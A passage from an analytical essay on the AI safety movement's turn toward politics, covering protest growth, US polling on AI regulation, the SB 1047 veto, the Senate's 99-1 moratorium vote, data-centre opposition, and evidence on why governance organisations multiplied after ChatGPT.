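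Violence also harms efforts to persuade officials, who may avoid anyone they associate with it. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

Activists also disagree about peaceful lawbreaking. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens Stop AI's approach to that of Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group. Social Change Lab found that Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, was unpopular but greatly increased attention to home insulation, and that more moderate groups then made progress. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, nevertheless considers such tactics "extremely counterproductive" for AI because he thinks they would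 let AI companies dismiss their opponents as criminals.

A longer takeoff gives the movement more time to grow, but it also makes the problem worse, because one of its supporters is more likely to commit an act so shocking that it discredits the whole movement. If the chance of such an act were 5 per cent each year, an invented figure, the chance of at least one would be 14 per cent over three years and 40 per cent over ten.

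### How quickly a movement can grow

Miller takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion quickly even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. Changing the law took much longer. Campaigners formed their committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and abolished slavery itself roughly three decades later. A movement that slow would be useful only if takeoff lasted for decades or was still decades away.

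AI protests have grown faster than that, but from almost nothing. A PauseAI protest in London in summer 2025 drew a few dozen people. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a march there in February 2026 peaked at about 300. In November, Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported "hundreds" at another, so growth may have slowed. If attendance doubled every six months from 300, it would take a little over four years to reach 100,000, the number MIRI wants before it will hold its march on Washington.

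Alarming events can speed up the recruitment of volunteers. PauseAI was getting roughly 50 new volunteers a week before the attack on Hugging Face and about 100 a week afterwards. In the week when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone, 681 people volunteered. A gradual takeoff would probably bring more such events and give organisers time to turn volunteers into a movement that politicians notice.

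But a campaign that waited for takeoff to begin would still have too little time to grow. At the assumed rate of growth, marches that drew 300 people at the start of a three-year takeoff would draw about 19,000 by the end. Campaigners who want voters to influence a takeoff of that length therefore need to recruit most of those voters before it begins.

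## Does public opinion change what governments do?

The marches are small, but much of what the marchers want is popular. Most Americans want more regulation of AI and think companies are developing it too fast. If legislators followed the polls, nobody would need to hold large marches, and even a takeoff of a few years might give voters time to get the rules they want.

Polls on AI may measure how much people worry about it, whether they want the government to regulate it, or its *salience*, which is how much it matters to voters compared with other issues. Someone can fear AI, want strict laws on it, and still choose a candidate based on food prices.

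### What Americans have told pollsters

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a survey of 2,000 American adults that YouGov conducted from 6 to 14 June 2018. In the survey, 82 per cent agreed that AI and robots "are technologies that require careful management" and 6 per cent disagreed, though a person could agree without wanting new laws. More people supported developing AI (41 per cent) than opposed it (22 per cent).

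The same 2018 survey asked respondents about 15 possible global disasters. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, they rated harm from AI among the less likely and less damaging over the next ten years. They wanted someone to manage AI but did not treat it as a pressing danger, even though the median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance that machines would beat the typical person at almost every economically important task by 2028.

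The Pew Research Center has the longest series of comparable survey answers about worry over AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The 2021 version of the question also explained what AI programs do. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults.

| Date | More concerned (%) | More excited (%) | Equally both (%) |
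|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 18 | 45 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 15 | 46 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 10 | 36 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 11 | 38 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 10 | 38 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 9 | 37 |

Concern rose by 14 points in under eight months, as ChatGPT spread and well-known scientists gave their first warnings. It then barely changed for three years, while AI became far more capable. Believers in a gradual takeoff expect a series of warnings to alarm people in stages, but so far concern has jumped only once. Pew's question is about daily life, so it may miss fear of systems that people can't use, and Pew last asked it just before the attack on Hugging Face.

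Support for slowing AI was already high in 2023. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July that year for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for stricter rules. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 72 per cent preferred slowing AI development and 8 per cent preferred speeding it up. In the same survey, 56 per cent supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 per cent did not, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

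It is harder to tell whether that support has grown. In a September 2026 survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that just under half said "too fast" when asked a similar question in 2023. The 2026 figure is about 15 points higher, but the real change may be only a few points, because 19 per cent of the 2023 respondents said they were uncertain, while almost everyone in 2026 gave one of the three answers. Among those with an opinion in 2023, about 60 per cent said "too fast".

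Demand for regulation seems to have risen during 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation in October, up six points from December 2025, while 12 per cent wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but others get similar results. A University of Pennsylvania survey found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53 per cent of Republicans (The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*).

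People who worry more about AI are not always more likely to want government action. AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned about AI than people over 60. But Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters in which 69 per cent of those under 30 called regulation urgent, against 84 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Low expectations of government may be part of the reason. The same month, two-thirds of Americans told CBS News (2026) that government policy would probably or certainly fail to make sure people use AI appropriately.

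The public also wants things that are hard to combine. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, people wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it, but most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Fox News found voters split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries, with six in ten Democrats in favour and six in ten Republicans preferring to act alone. A president could cite these polls to support domestic safety rules or a race with China. The worldwide halt MIRI proposes would need international agreement, which has much less cross-party support than domestic regulation.

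### Why wide support moves few votes

Voters can dislike AI intensely without choosing a candidate because of it. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. But AIPI admitted when it launched in 2023 that AI was less salient than other political issues. Navigator Research found in October 2026 that more Americans wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but they still ranked it behind inflation and the economy.

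A simple calculation shows why that matters to a politician. Let *s* be the share of voters who would switch candidates over AI, and suppose their views match the country's, with a fraction *f* wanting more regulation and a fraction *a* wanting less. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the candidate who favours regulation improves the margin by

2*s*(*f* − *a*)

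With Navigator's figures of 0.66 and 0.12, and a hypothetical 3 per cent of voters willing to switch, the gain is 3.2 points. Doubling the share who would switch raises it to 6.5 points. If that share stayed at 3 per cent but everyone in the country came to support regulation, the gain would be 6 points. Campaigners therefore stand to gain more by making AI matter to people who already agree with them than by converting the rest.

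Voters also need to know whom to reward. In the AP-NORC survey, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party was better at it. Neither party yet has much electoral incentive to act on the issue.

### How a question changes the answer

In the summer of 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a safety bill for developers of the largest AI models. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 28 per cent of likely voters supported it and 46 per cent opposed it. A month later, AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* put support at 62 per cent and opposition at 25, a difference of 55 points in net support from the first poll. Both were online polls of about a thousand likely California voters, with margins of error of three or four points.

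Respondents to the first poll, which the Chamber of Commerce promoted, read that the bill would create a new agency, that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some said companies would leave and take jobs with them. The question included no argument for the bill. Just before it, respondents had read that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained that the question described a bill nobody had proposed, and a Democratic strategist told The American Prospect that the question was "really badly biased".

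AIPI's director wrote the second poll's questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation. The main question listed what the bill required and then gave an argument from each side. Opponents said the bill would concentrate power in a few companies and harm open-source AI. Supporters said future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The supporters' argument came last, which may have helped them a little, but a critic of regulation had agreed to the wording, so this poll gives a much better estimate than the first.

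Even so, the 62 per cent support was weakly held. When the same respondents read fuller arguments from both sides, 54 per cent agreed more with the supporters and 28 per cent with the opponents. When the question named prominent people on each side, the figures were 48 and 33, so the lead had shrunk from 37 points to 15 within one questionnaire. In an earlier survey by AIPI (2024), 38 per cent weren't sure how their legislators should vote on the bill. A well-funded campaign could probably sway many of these people.

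Smaller changes in wording have less effect. YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent support for a pause on AI research in spring 2023, and Rethink Priorities, using a more neutral question, estimated 51 per cent, still twice the share opposed. The answers offered can have a larger effect. AI Impacts lists a 2023 poll by Public First (the research firm, not the political network) in which people could say that AI development should continue at about the same pace. Thirty-nine per cent chose that answer, and only 33 per cent wanted to slow down. AI Impacts also notes that in three surveys between 6 and 22 per cent of people said AI was already smarter than humans, so a difference of a few points in an AI poll means very little.

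### Whether arguments change minds

In an experiment in their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe showed different messages to randomly chosen respondents and then asked about military AI and cooperation with China. Information about the risks of an arms race slightly reduced support for investing in military AI. A message about AI's threat to humanity had no detectable effect on what people wanted the government to do.

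Later experiments have changed people's beliefs about risk more easily than their behaviour. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, asked American and Dutch respondents what might cause human extinction, before and after showing them news articles or videos about AI. More named AI afterwards. But people who answer the same question before and after a video about AI can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

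The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used a stronger design, randomly assigning 10,800 British and American participants in three experiments to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. This counts against critics' claim that campaigners who talk about extinction distract the public from problems such as biased algorithms. Participants still worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

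In March 2026, Social Change Lab tested people's willingness to act by randomly assigning 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. It ranked the topics on an index, where environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the study measured action as well as opinion. But signing takes only a minute, and a message that produces signatures may not change anyone's vote two years later.

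Political messages often wear off quickly. When Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised the timing of television advertisements in the 2006 race for governor of Texas, they found large effects that mostly disappeared within about a week. But the rise in concern about AI that Pew recorded in 2023 has lasted three years. People had used the chatbots themselves and kept hearing about them, which a single article or video can't reproduce. A campaign that wants voters to remember AI at an election will have to repeat its message constantly or depend on events.

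### What research on other issues suggests

In a 2003 review of research on opinion and policy, the sociologist Paul Burstein concluded that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases where scholars had measured its effect, and that the effect was stronger on issues the public considered important. The effect remained strong even after researchers accounted for interest groups and parties. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also cites research on American states by Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw as evidence that public opinion has shaped policy.

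Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found much less public influence in 2014. They compared 1,779 survey questions about proposed national policies with what the government then did. Once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and organised interest groups, the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect. The status quo also had a large advantage. When 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time.

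Critics replied that when the affluent get the policies they want, average citizens usually do too, because they want the same ones. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle class and of the rich agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions in the same data. On the rest, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time.

AI may be an issue on which richer and poorer people disagree. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe found that 59 per cent of people in households earning over $100,000 supported developing AI, against 33 per cent in households earning under $30,000. But recent majorities for regulation are so broad that they must include many affluent people. The clearer split is between the general public and the companies that would have to obey the rules, and Burstein differs from Gilens and Page on which side is likely to prevail. Burstein's review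 suggests that the public has a good chance if AI becomes salient. The status quo advantage that Gilens and Page found applies either way, and it fits well with what has happened to AI policy.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 with votes from both parties in late August 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that Congress had not managed to do the same. According to Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models they controlled, and it would have let the attorney general hold them liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, two weeks after the poll that AIPI designed with Ball.

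Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he mentioned early on that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

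It is hard to accept the main objection as decisive, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models above a very large compute threshold. SB 53 burdens companies less, because it mostly requires disclosure and lacks SB 1047's strongest requirements, such as that developers be able to shut a model down. Newsom seems to have been willing to regulate the largest developers as long as the rules didn't burden them much.

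Supporters of the bill blamed lobbying for the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a California State Senate press release that the veto showed the power of "the deep pocketed tech industry". Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* describes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as the loudest opponent but perhaps not the most influential. Newsom had no clear party line to follow. A Democrat had written the bill and most Democratic voters supported it, but prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

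Public opinion on the other side had very little influence. A writer in The Guardian observed that polls showed year after year that people worry about AI, favour regulation and don't trust companies to police themselves. But Newsom had no reason to expect many Californians to vote against him over a bill that more than a third of them had no view on. Opinion may have had some influence on what came next, since he felt obliged to endorse the bill's purpose while rejecting it and then signed a milder version, though the industry's objections apparently decided how much milder it was.

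### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from President Trump's tax bill a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Newspapers called the provision a moratorium, meaning a pause on regulation rather than on AI. It had been a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

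Two polls make this look like a victory for public opinion over money, but groups that opposed the provision paid for both. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reports a survey of 763 voters conducted two weeks earlier. In a May poll reported in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 70 per cent endorsed a statement that Congress should not block state laws because doing so could weaken protections for children online, so the wording itself included a reason to oppose the provision.

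But senators also heard from people who are much harder to ignore than poll respondents. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. The moratorium would have taken away some of their own power. The AP's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* (2025) describes weeks of criticism from governors of both parties before the vote. Republican senators could therefore oppose the White House and still side with leading Republicans at home.

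The 99-1 vote overstates the opposition to the provision, because supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it once it was certain to lose. Days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a leading critic, had agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version that exempted some state laws. If she had kept to that deal, the provision might have passed. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that after the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the provision he had championed.

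Voters probably helped by making the provision awkward to defend, especially once Blackburn and others had connected it with children's safety. State officials did more, because they gave senators in both parties a reason to act at a particular moment. The win was temporary. By November the provision's backers were trying to attach a similar one to a military spending bill, even though public opinion had not changed. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* found that 57 per cent of voters opposed this and 19 per cent supported it, again a ratio of three to one.

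### Local fights over data centres

Opposition to data centres has produced the quickest results. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states were organising against them, more than twice as many as three months earlier. By one count, local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near their community.

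In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with about 1,800 signatures was enough to end a project. The same number would have little effect in California, which has more than 20 million registered voters. Town councillors also live among the people who will pay higher electricity bills or hear the cooling fans, so they know their constituents care and may remember the issue at the next election.

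The developers have money and make attractive promises. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, residents received flyers offering hundreds of millions of dollars in investment if they accepted a $165 billion project. Local leaders often want the tax revenue. Political parties have little stake, because opponents come from across the political spectrum. When a project fails, public opinion is usually the best explanation, since few other powerful groups had much reason to stop it.

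Campaigns against data centres have an advantage over campaigns for AI safety laws. A developer normally needs permission to build, so opponents only have to persuade officials to refuse. The Senate vote was similar, because the public wanted Congress to leave state powers as they were. SB 1047 would have placed new requirements on companies, and the public lost. Campaigners for a pause face the same problem as SB 1047's supporters, because American companies can train a new model without a licence. If a law required one, opponents could try to persuade officials to refuse licences, as they do with permission for data centres. But companies would fight that law, because it would also be a new requirement.

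The refusals do little directly for AI safety. A company that fails in one county can try another, and many of the stalled projects may eventually go ahead. But delays across the country could slow the growth of computing power a little, which would give governments more time whether or not the protesters care about takeoff.

### How long majorities have waited

The table shows the time between a poll that found majority support and a binding rule of roughly the kind people wanted. Majority support may have existed before the polls, in which case the real waits were longer.

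| What a majority supported | Poll | Binding rule | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful management of AI and robots, European Union | 2017 | EU AI Act, August 2024 | About 7 years |
| Careful management of AI and robots, United States | June 2018 | SB 53, January 2026, in California only | 7 years 7 months |
| A pause on AI research, United States | Spring 2023 | None by December 2026 | Over 3½ years so far |
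| A federal agency for AI | July 2023 | None by December 2026 | 3 years 5 months so far |
| SB 1047's safety rules, California | September 2024 | SB 53, January 2026, much weaker | 16 months |

None of this proves that the polls caused the laws. The two longest waits began when hardly anybody outside the field thought AI was urgent, so legislators would probably act faster now. But the majorities for federal action date from the year when AI was in the news every day and senators were holding special meetings about it, and they have already waited longer than a three-year takeoff would last.

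California was faster partly because the majority there supported a particular bill, which a legislator had already drafted and was willing to bring back after the veto. People who told pollsters they wanted a pause had no such bill in Congress. An organisation preparing for a short takeoff would therefore gain little from another poll showing that two-thirds of Americans want regulation, and more from a drafted bill, sponsors in both parties, and enough voters in their districts who would notice if the bill failed.

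## Which explanation fits the order of events?

Legislators were slow to follow the polls, but for most of the 2010s hardly anyone in AI safety was asking them to act. People in the field may have turned to governments and the public because they came to expect a gradual takeoff. Other possible reasons are that timelines shortened while alignment research failed, that ChatGPT made officials willing to listen, and that chips gave governments something to control. These explanations make different predictions about when the governance turn happened, who took part and what reasons they gave.

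### When governance organisations appeared

If belief in gradual takeoff drove the turn, new governance organisations should have become more common soon after Christiano's 2018 essay. One researcher's September 2025 list of AI safety organisations allows a rough check. Excluding a duplicate, it gives starting years for 45 non-technical organisations, which do policy research, advocacy and similar work, and 69 technical ones.

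| Years | New non-technical organisations | New technical organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 2 | 5 |
| 2017–18 | 6 | 3 |
| 2019–20 | 5 | 3 |
| 2021–22 | 6 | 23 |
| 2023–24 | 18 | 25 |

About three new non-technical organisations started each year from 2017 to 2022, with no rise after the essay, and then the rate tripled. If they had kept starting at random, at an average of three a year, the chance of 18 or more in two years would have been less than one in 10,000.

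Technical organisations multiplied earlier, after developers got access to GPT-3 in 2020, and the rate hardly rose again after ChatGPT. This fits the ChatGPT explanation well, because technical researchers had already seen from GPT-3 how quickly language models were improving and so learned less from ChatGPT than officials and voters did. The growth in technical organisations also counts against the idea that failing alignment research pushed the whole field into politics. MIRI gave up on its main research programme in 2020, but 48 new technical groups started over the next four years.

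The list probably misses some organisations that closed, which would make earlier years look quieter than they were. But two-thirds of the non-technical organisations that started in 2021–22 would have to be missing for those years to match 2023–24. The yearly counts from 2021 to 2024 were 2, 4, 7 and 11, so the rise could have begun shortly before ChatGPT, though the four in 2022 were no more than in 2018. Three of the 18 newest organisations, with 85 of the 184 staff, are government bodies: the British and American AI safety institutes and the European AI Office. Changed forecasts among AI safety researchers can't directly explain why governments hired those 85 people.

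Public advocacy started later than governance research. Of the nine organisations listed as advocacy groups, two date from 2014 and seven from 2022 or later, counting MIRI from its change of strategy. Advocates are still a minority. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the advocacy organisation CeSIA, estimates that the United States has about 3.6 researchers per advocate. The essay also counts 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Its author admits to having a stake in the argument.

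Staff numbers seem to show an even bigger shift, though some of it comes from counting differently. The researcher who compiled the list estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work. By 2025 the estimates were 600 and 500, so the non-technical share had risen from 25 to 45 per cent. For example, when readers disputed the earlier figures in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, one suggestion was to count about five people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had 21 research fellows. The 2025 list counts 25 people there, though someone who works at the centre thought perhaps a quarter of them were relevant.

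The yearly staff graph has the opposite problem. It assigns each organisation its 2025 size from the year it started, so it shows GovAI with 40 people in 2018, although GovAI had only nine core researchers in 2020. This overstates staff numbers in the early years and understates later growth, so the organisations' starting years are better evidence than the staff totals.

### Whether funding changed direction

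Funding rose before ChatGPT, but too unevenly to reveal a turning point. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fits a straight line to the funder's yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 and finds an increase of about $9 million a year after inflation, but the line accounts for only about 40 per cent of the variation between years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates of $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019. It attributes the swings in Open Philanthropy's totals to large multi-year grants. The 2019 estimate is smaller than one such grant, the $55 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for CSET that January, so it must either spread that grant over several years or leave it out.

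Judging by the same overview, a sudden abundance of money is unlikely to have caused the growth in governance organisations. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, so the number of new governance organisations tripled just after a major funder had disappeared. But other donors still had money. The Future of Life Institute had received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023.

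Open Philanthropy did change what it funded. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts the grants by purpose and leaves out *evaluations*, which are tests of what AI systems can do. Without evaluations, technical grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. Evaluations received 68 per cent of the technical money in 2024.

Regulators need evaluations, which are technical work. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reports that the American and British governments were already using some of the tests Open Philanthropy had funded. A researcher could therefore take part in the turn toward governments without leaving technical work. The grant analysis is only weak evidence of a deliberate shift, because it classified most grants by name alone and multi-year grants could have inflated its 2022 figure.

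Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also reports that its AI governance team issued its first public call for proposals in 2024, when he saw less political appetite for AI safety than in 2023. The field kept building governance organisations after the excitement over ChatGPT had faded, so something else must have sustained the expansion, even if ChatGPT started it.

### People whose careers don't match their forecasts

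Some people took politics seriously without believing in a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky called for a moratorium, and Bostrom started a policy research centre in 2015. Believing in a gradual takeoff was also not enough to bring the leading gradualists into policy early. Christiano did technical research until he joined the American AI Safety Institute in 2024, six years after his essay, and Buck Shlegeris used the prospect of a gradual takeoff to decide which technical research to do.

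These examples rule out only a strict version of the claim. Suppose 10 per cent of people who expect a fast takeoff go into policy, and 20 per cent of those who expect a gradual one. Expecting a gradual takeoff would then double a person's chance of going into policy, but 80 per cent of the people who expect one would still do something else. Well-known exceptions would be easy to find, as they are in reality. Measuring the effect would require tracking many people's forecasts and jobs over several years.

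People also choose work that suits them. Becoming convinced that governments have time to act does not make a mathematician good at briefing ministers. One participant in a 2023 LessWrong discussion doubted that it would have helped to have technical researchers with no particular talent for talking to people plan media outreach.

One person in that discussion, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, had changed course months before ChatGPT came out. In 2022 the researcher did much less technical work and spent the time on outreach and introductory material, to prepare for a surge of public interest. The researcher expected language models to improve enough by 2023 for Google to see them as a threat to its search engine. Well-connected people at a rich person's party had also seemed much more anxious about AI than before. The researcher didn't mention takeoff speed. Because of this early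 work, the center was unusually well prepared when it organised the statement on extinction in May 2023.

### The reasons people gave in 2023

The discussion began when a long-time reader of LessWrong asked why the field had made so few preparations for persuading the wider world. The reader then asked several people whether this was because most researchers had expected AI to "foom", the forum's slang for taking off very quickly, and so thought public persuasion and policy were unlikely to matter.

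One person said that most people who worried about AGI had at first expected a fast takeoff, but that it was less clear whether a majority still did in more recent years. This person thought the expectation had perhaps contributed but was not the main reason. Another person gave it more weight, saying that until recently people had imagined that someone would develop AGI in a metaphorical basement and that a transformation would soon follow. This person said it wasn't clear until ChatGPT that fairly general AI would matter to governments well before full AGI.

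The basement scenario combines two beliefs, that takeoff would be fast and that a lone inventor could start it. Someone else recalled that in the early 2000s people thought insight mattered far more than resources, so they pictured a bright person working at home. The reader who asked the question agreed that public policy made no sense if that person was the main danger. But someone could stop believing in the lone inventor because chips are expensive and still expect a fast takeoff in a large company. This answer therefore supports the compute explanation at least as much as the gradual-takeoff one.

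A former staff member of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave the most detailed answer, which was mainly about a lack of people. In about 2019, staff there discussed the growing hostility between AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers. The two groups could have sent people to each other's conferences or explained their concerns in each other's language, but nobody had time. One junior person spent about a fifth of their working hours on a project about how to communicate well about extinction risks. The former staff member still thought the institute had chosen well, because its senior people were doing more valuable things. Toby Ord, for example, was writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk that some people at the United Nations later read.

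But the lack of people also needs explaining, because the field could afford to hire and for years hired mostly technical researchers. If it did so because its leaders expected a fast takeoff, then that expectation was part of the reason nobody had time for outreach.

Others attributed the neglect to distrust. One person said that people around MIRI and LessWrong had resisted marketing to the general public, partly because a mass movement would bring in members who couldn't discuss the subject carefully. Another considered every new recruit a liability, especially clever or powerful ones. Another complaint was that nobody had a good plan for dealing with AI risk, so there was nothing useful to ask the public to support. None of these objections depends on takeoff speed.

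Some people rejected the premise. One thought public communication had gone well since ChatGPT, thanks to twenty years of groundwork. Another, who had spent a year and a half in Washington, had met about a hundred people who worked on AI policy or whose work was motivated by it. Most had started before 2022. They tended to put the chance of extinction at 0.5 to 10 per cent, whereas 30 per cent or more was common on LessWrong. Evidently many people went into AI policy without sharing MIRI's pessimism.

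These answers are weak evidence about causes because the reader suggested the fast-takeoff explanation in the question, and people may misremember their old reasons. The written record is also incomplete. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study with 17 experts, began from the observation that many of the field's strategic opinions existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Still, most respondents preferred a different explanation to the one the reader suggested.

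### Surveys before and after ChatGPT

In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people who seemed knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term importance. It asked for their overall plan for managing advanced AI and how they would feel about funding for each of 53 more specific goals, and 107 people replied. The length of that list suggests that the field already had a reason to exist. The 229 people contacted are also more than twice the estimate of 100 full-time workers for 2022, which suggests that many worked part-time or that the estimate was too low.

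A member of the Rethink Priorities team later wrote that ChatGPT and other events had changed which governance work was worth doing, partly by creating opportunities to influence policy. ChatGPT seems to have changed the priorities of people already working on governance as well as bringing new people into the field.

By 2023 experts agreed on many practical safety measures. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, found overwhelming support among 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for many practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous abilities and outside audits. But agreement on modest measures didn't mean that people were ready to ask for anything bigger. A technical researcher in the LessWrong discussion had expected the field's demands to grow gradually as more people became convinced. The researcher said that, with foresight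 of how suddenly interest would arrive, the field would ideally have had "huge asks" ready.

By February 2026 the field's leaders favoured political work. Organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, and 59 let them publish their answers. Advocacy and policy ranked highest, along with efforts to influence companies. Only 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14 options. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2033.

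The survey covered timelines but not takeoff speed, so it can't show which belief made people favour policy. The attendees were also a selected group, and one critic estimated that people like them represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

### Removing one cause at a time

The years from 2018 to 2022 give a rough idea of what would have happened if AI had progressed gradually but no company had released a good free chatbot. Christiano's argument was spreading and language models were improving, but few people outside the industry used them. Governance organisations kept appearing at a steady rate, some of them well funded. If that period had lasted longer, the field would probably have kept growing slowly until some other event alarmed governments. Claude Mythos was such an event, though officials were already used to chatbots by then.

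If nearly everyone in AI safety had expected a fast takeoff when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the field would probably still have approached governments in 2023, but more of it would have asked for a halt. MIRI held roughly that expectation and turned to politics anyway, partly because the public response to ChatGPT gave it hope, but it asked for a worldwide halt before dangerous AI existed. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed supported tests and audits, which are most useful if people have time to act on the results. Belief in gradual takeoff may therefore have affected what people asked governments to do more than whether they asked.

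MIRI is an imperfect proxy for the field because it was also unusually pessimistic about alignment. People who expected a fast takeoff but thought their research was going well might have continued it after ChatGPT's success.

### How scaling links the explanations

*Scaling* means improving AI mainly by training larger models on more data with more compute. It was behind most of the progress in language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and it contributed to every proposed cause of the governance turn:

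- Each model was somewhat better than the last, which made gradual progress easier to believe in.
- The improvements continued, so people expected human-level AI sooner.
- Models became useful long before they reached human level, so companies could sell them to the public.
- Training took so many chips that governments could hope to monitor it.

Scaling also made MIRI's old research less relevant, because MIRI had been looking for an alternative to the method AI companies were now scaling up.

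These causes therefore grew stronger together between 2020 and 2023, and no experiment can isolate the effect of each one. For example, AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022 and 2023, and their combined forecast for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT was released during the fourteen months between the surveys. Researchers may have changed their forecasts because of ChatGPT, or the same progress may have led to both ChatGPT and the new forecasts. Part of the difference could also come from who answered, since AI Impacts reports that the second survey had 2,778 participants from six academic venues, while the first had about 700 from two.

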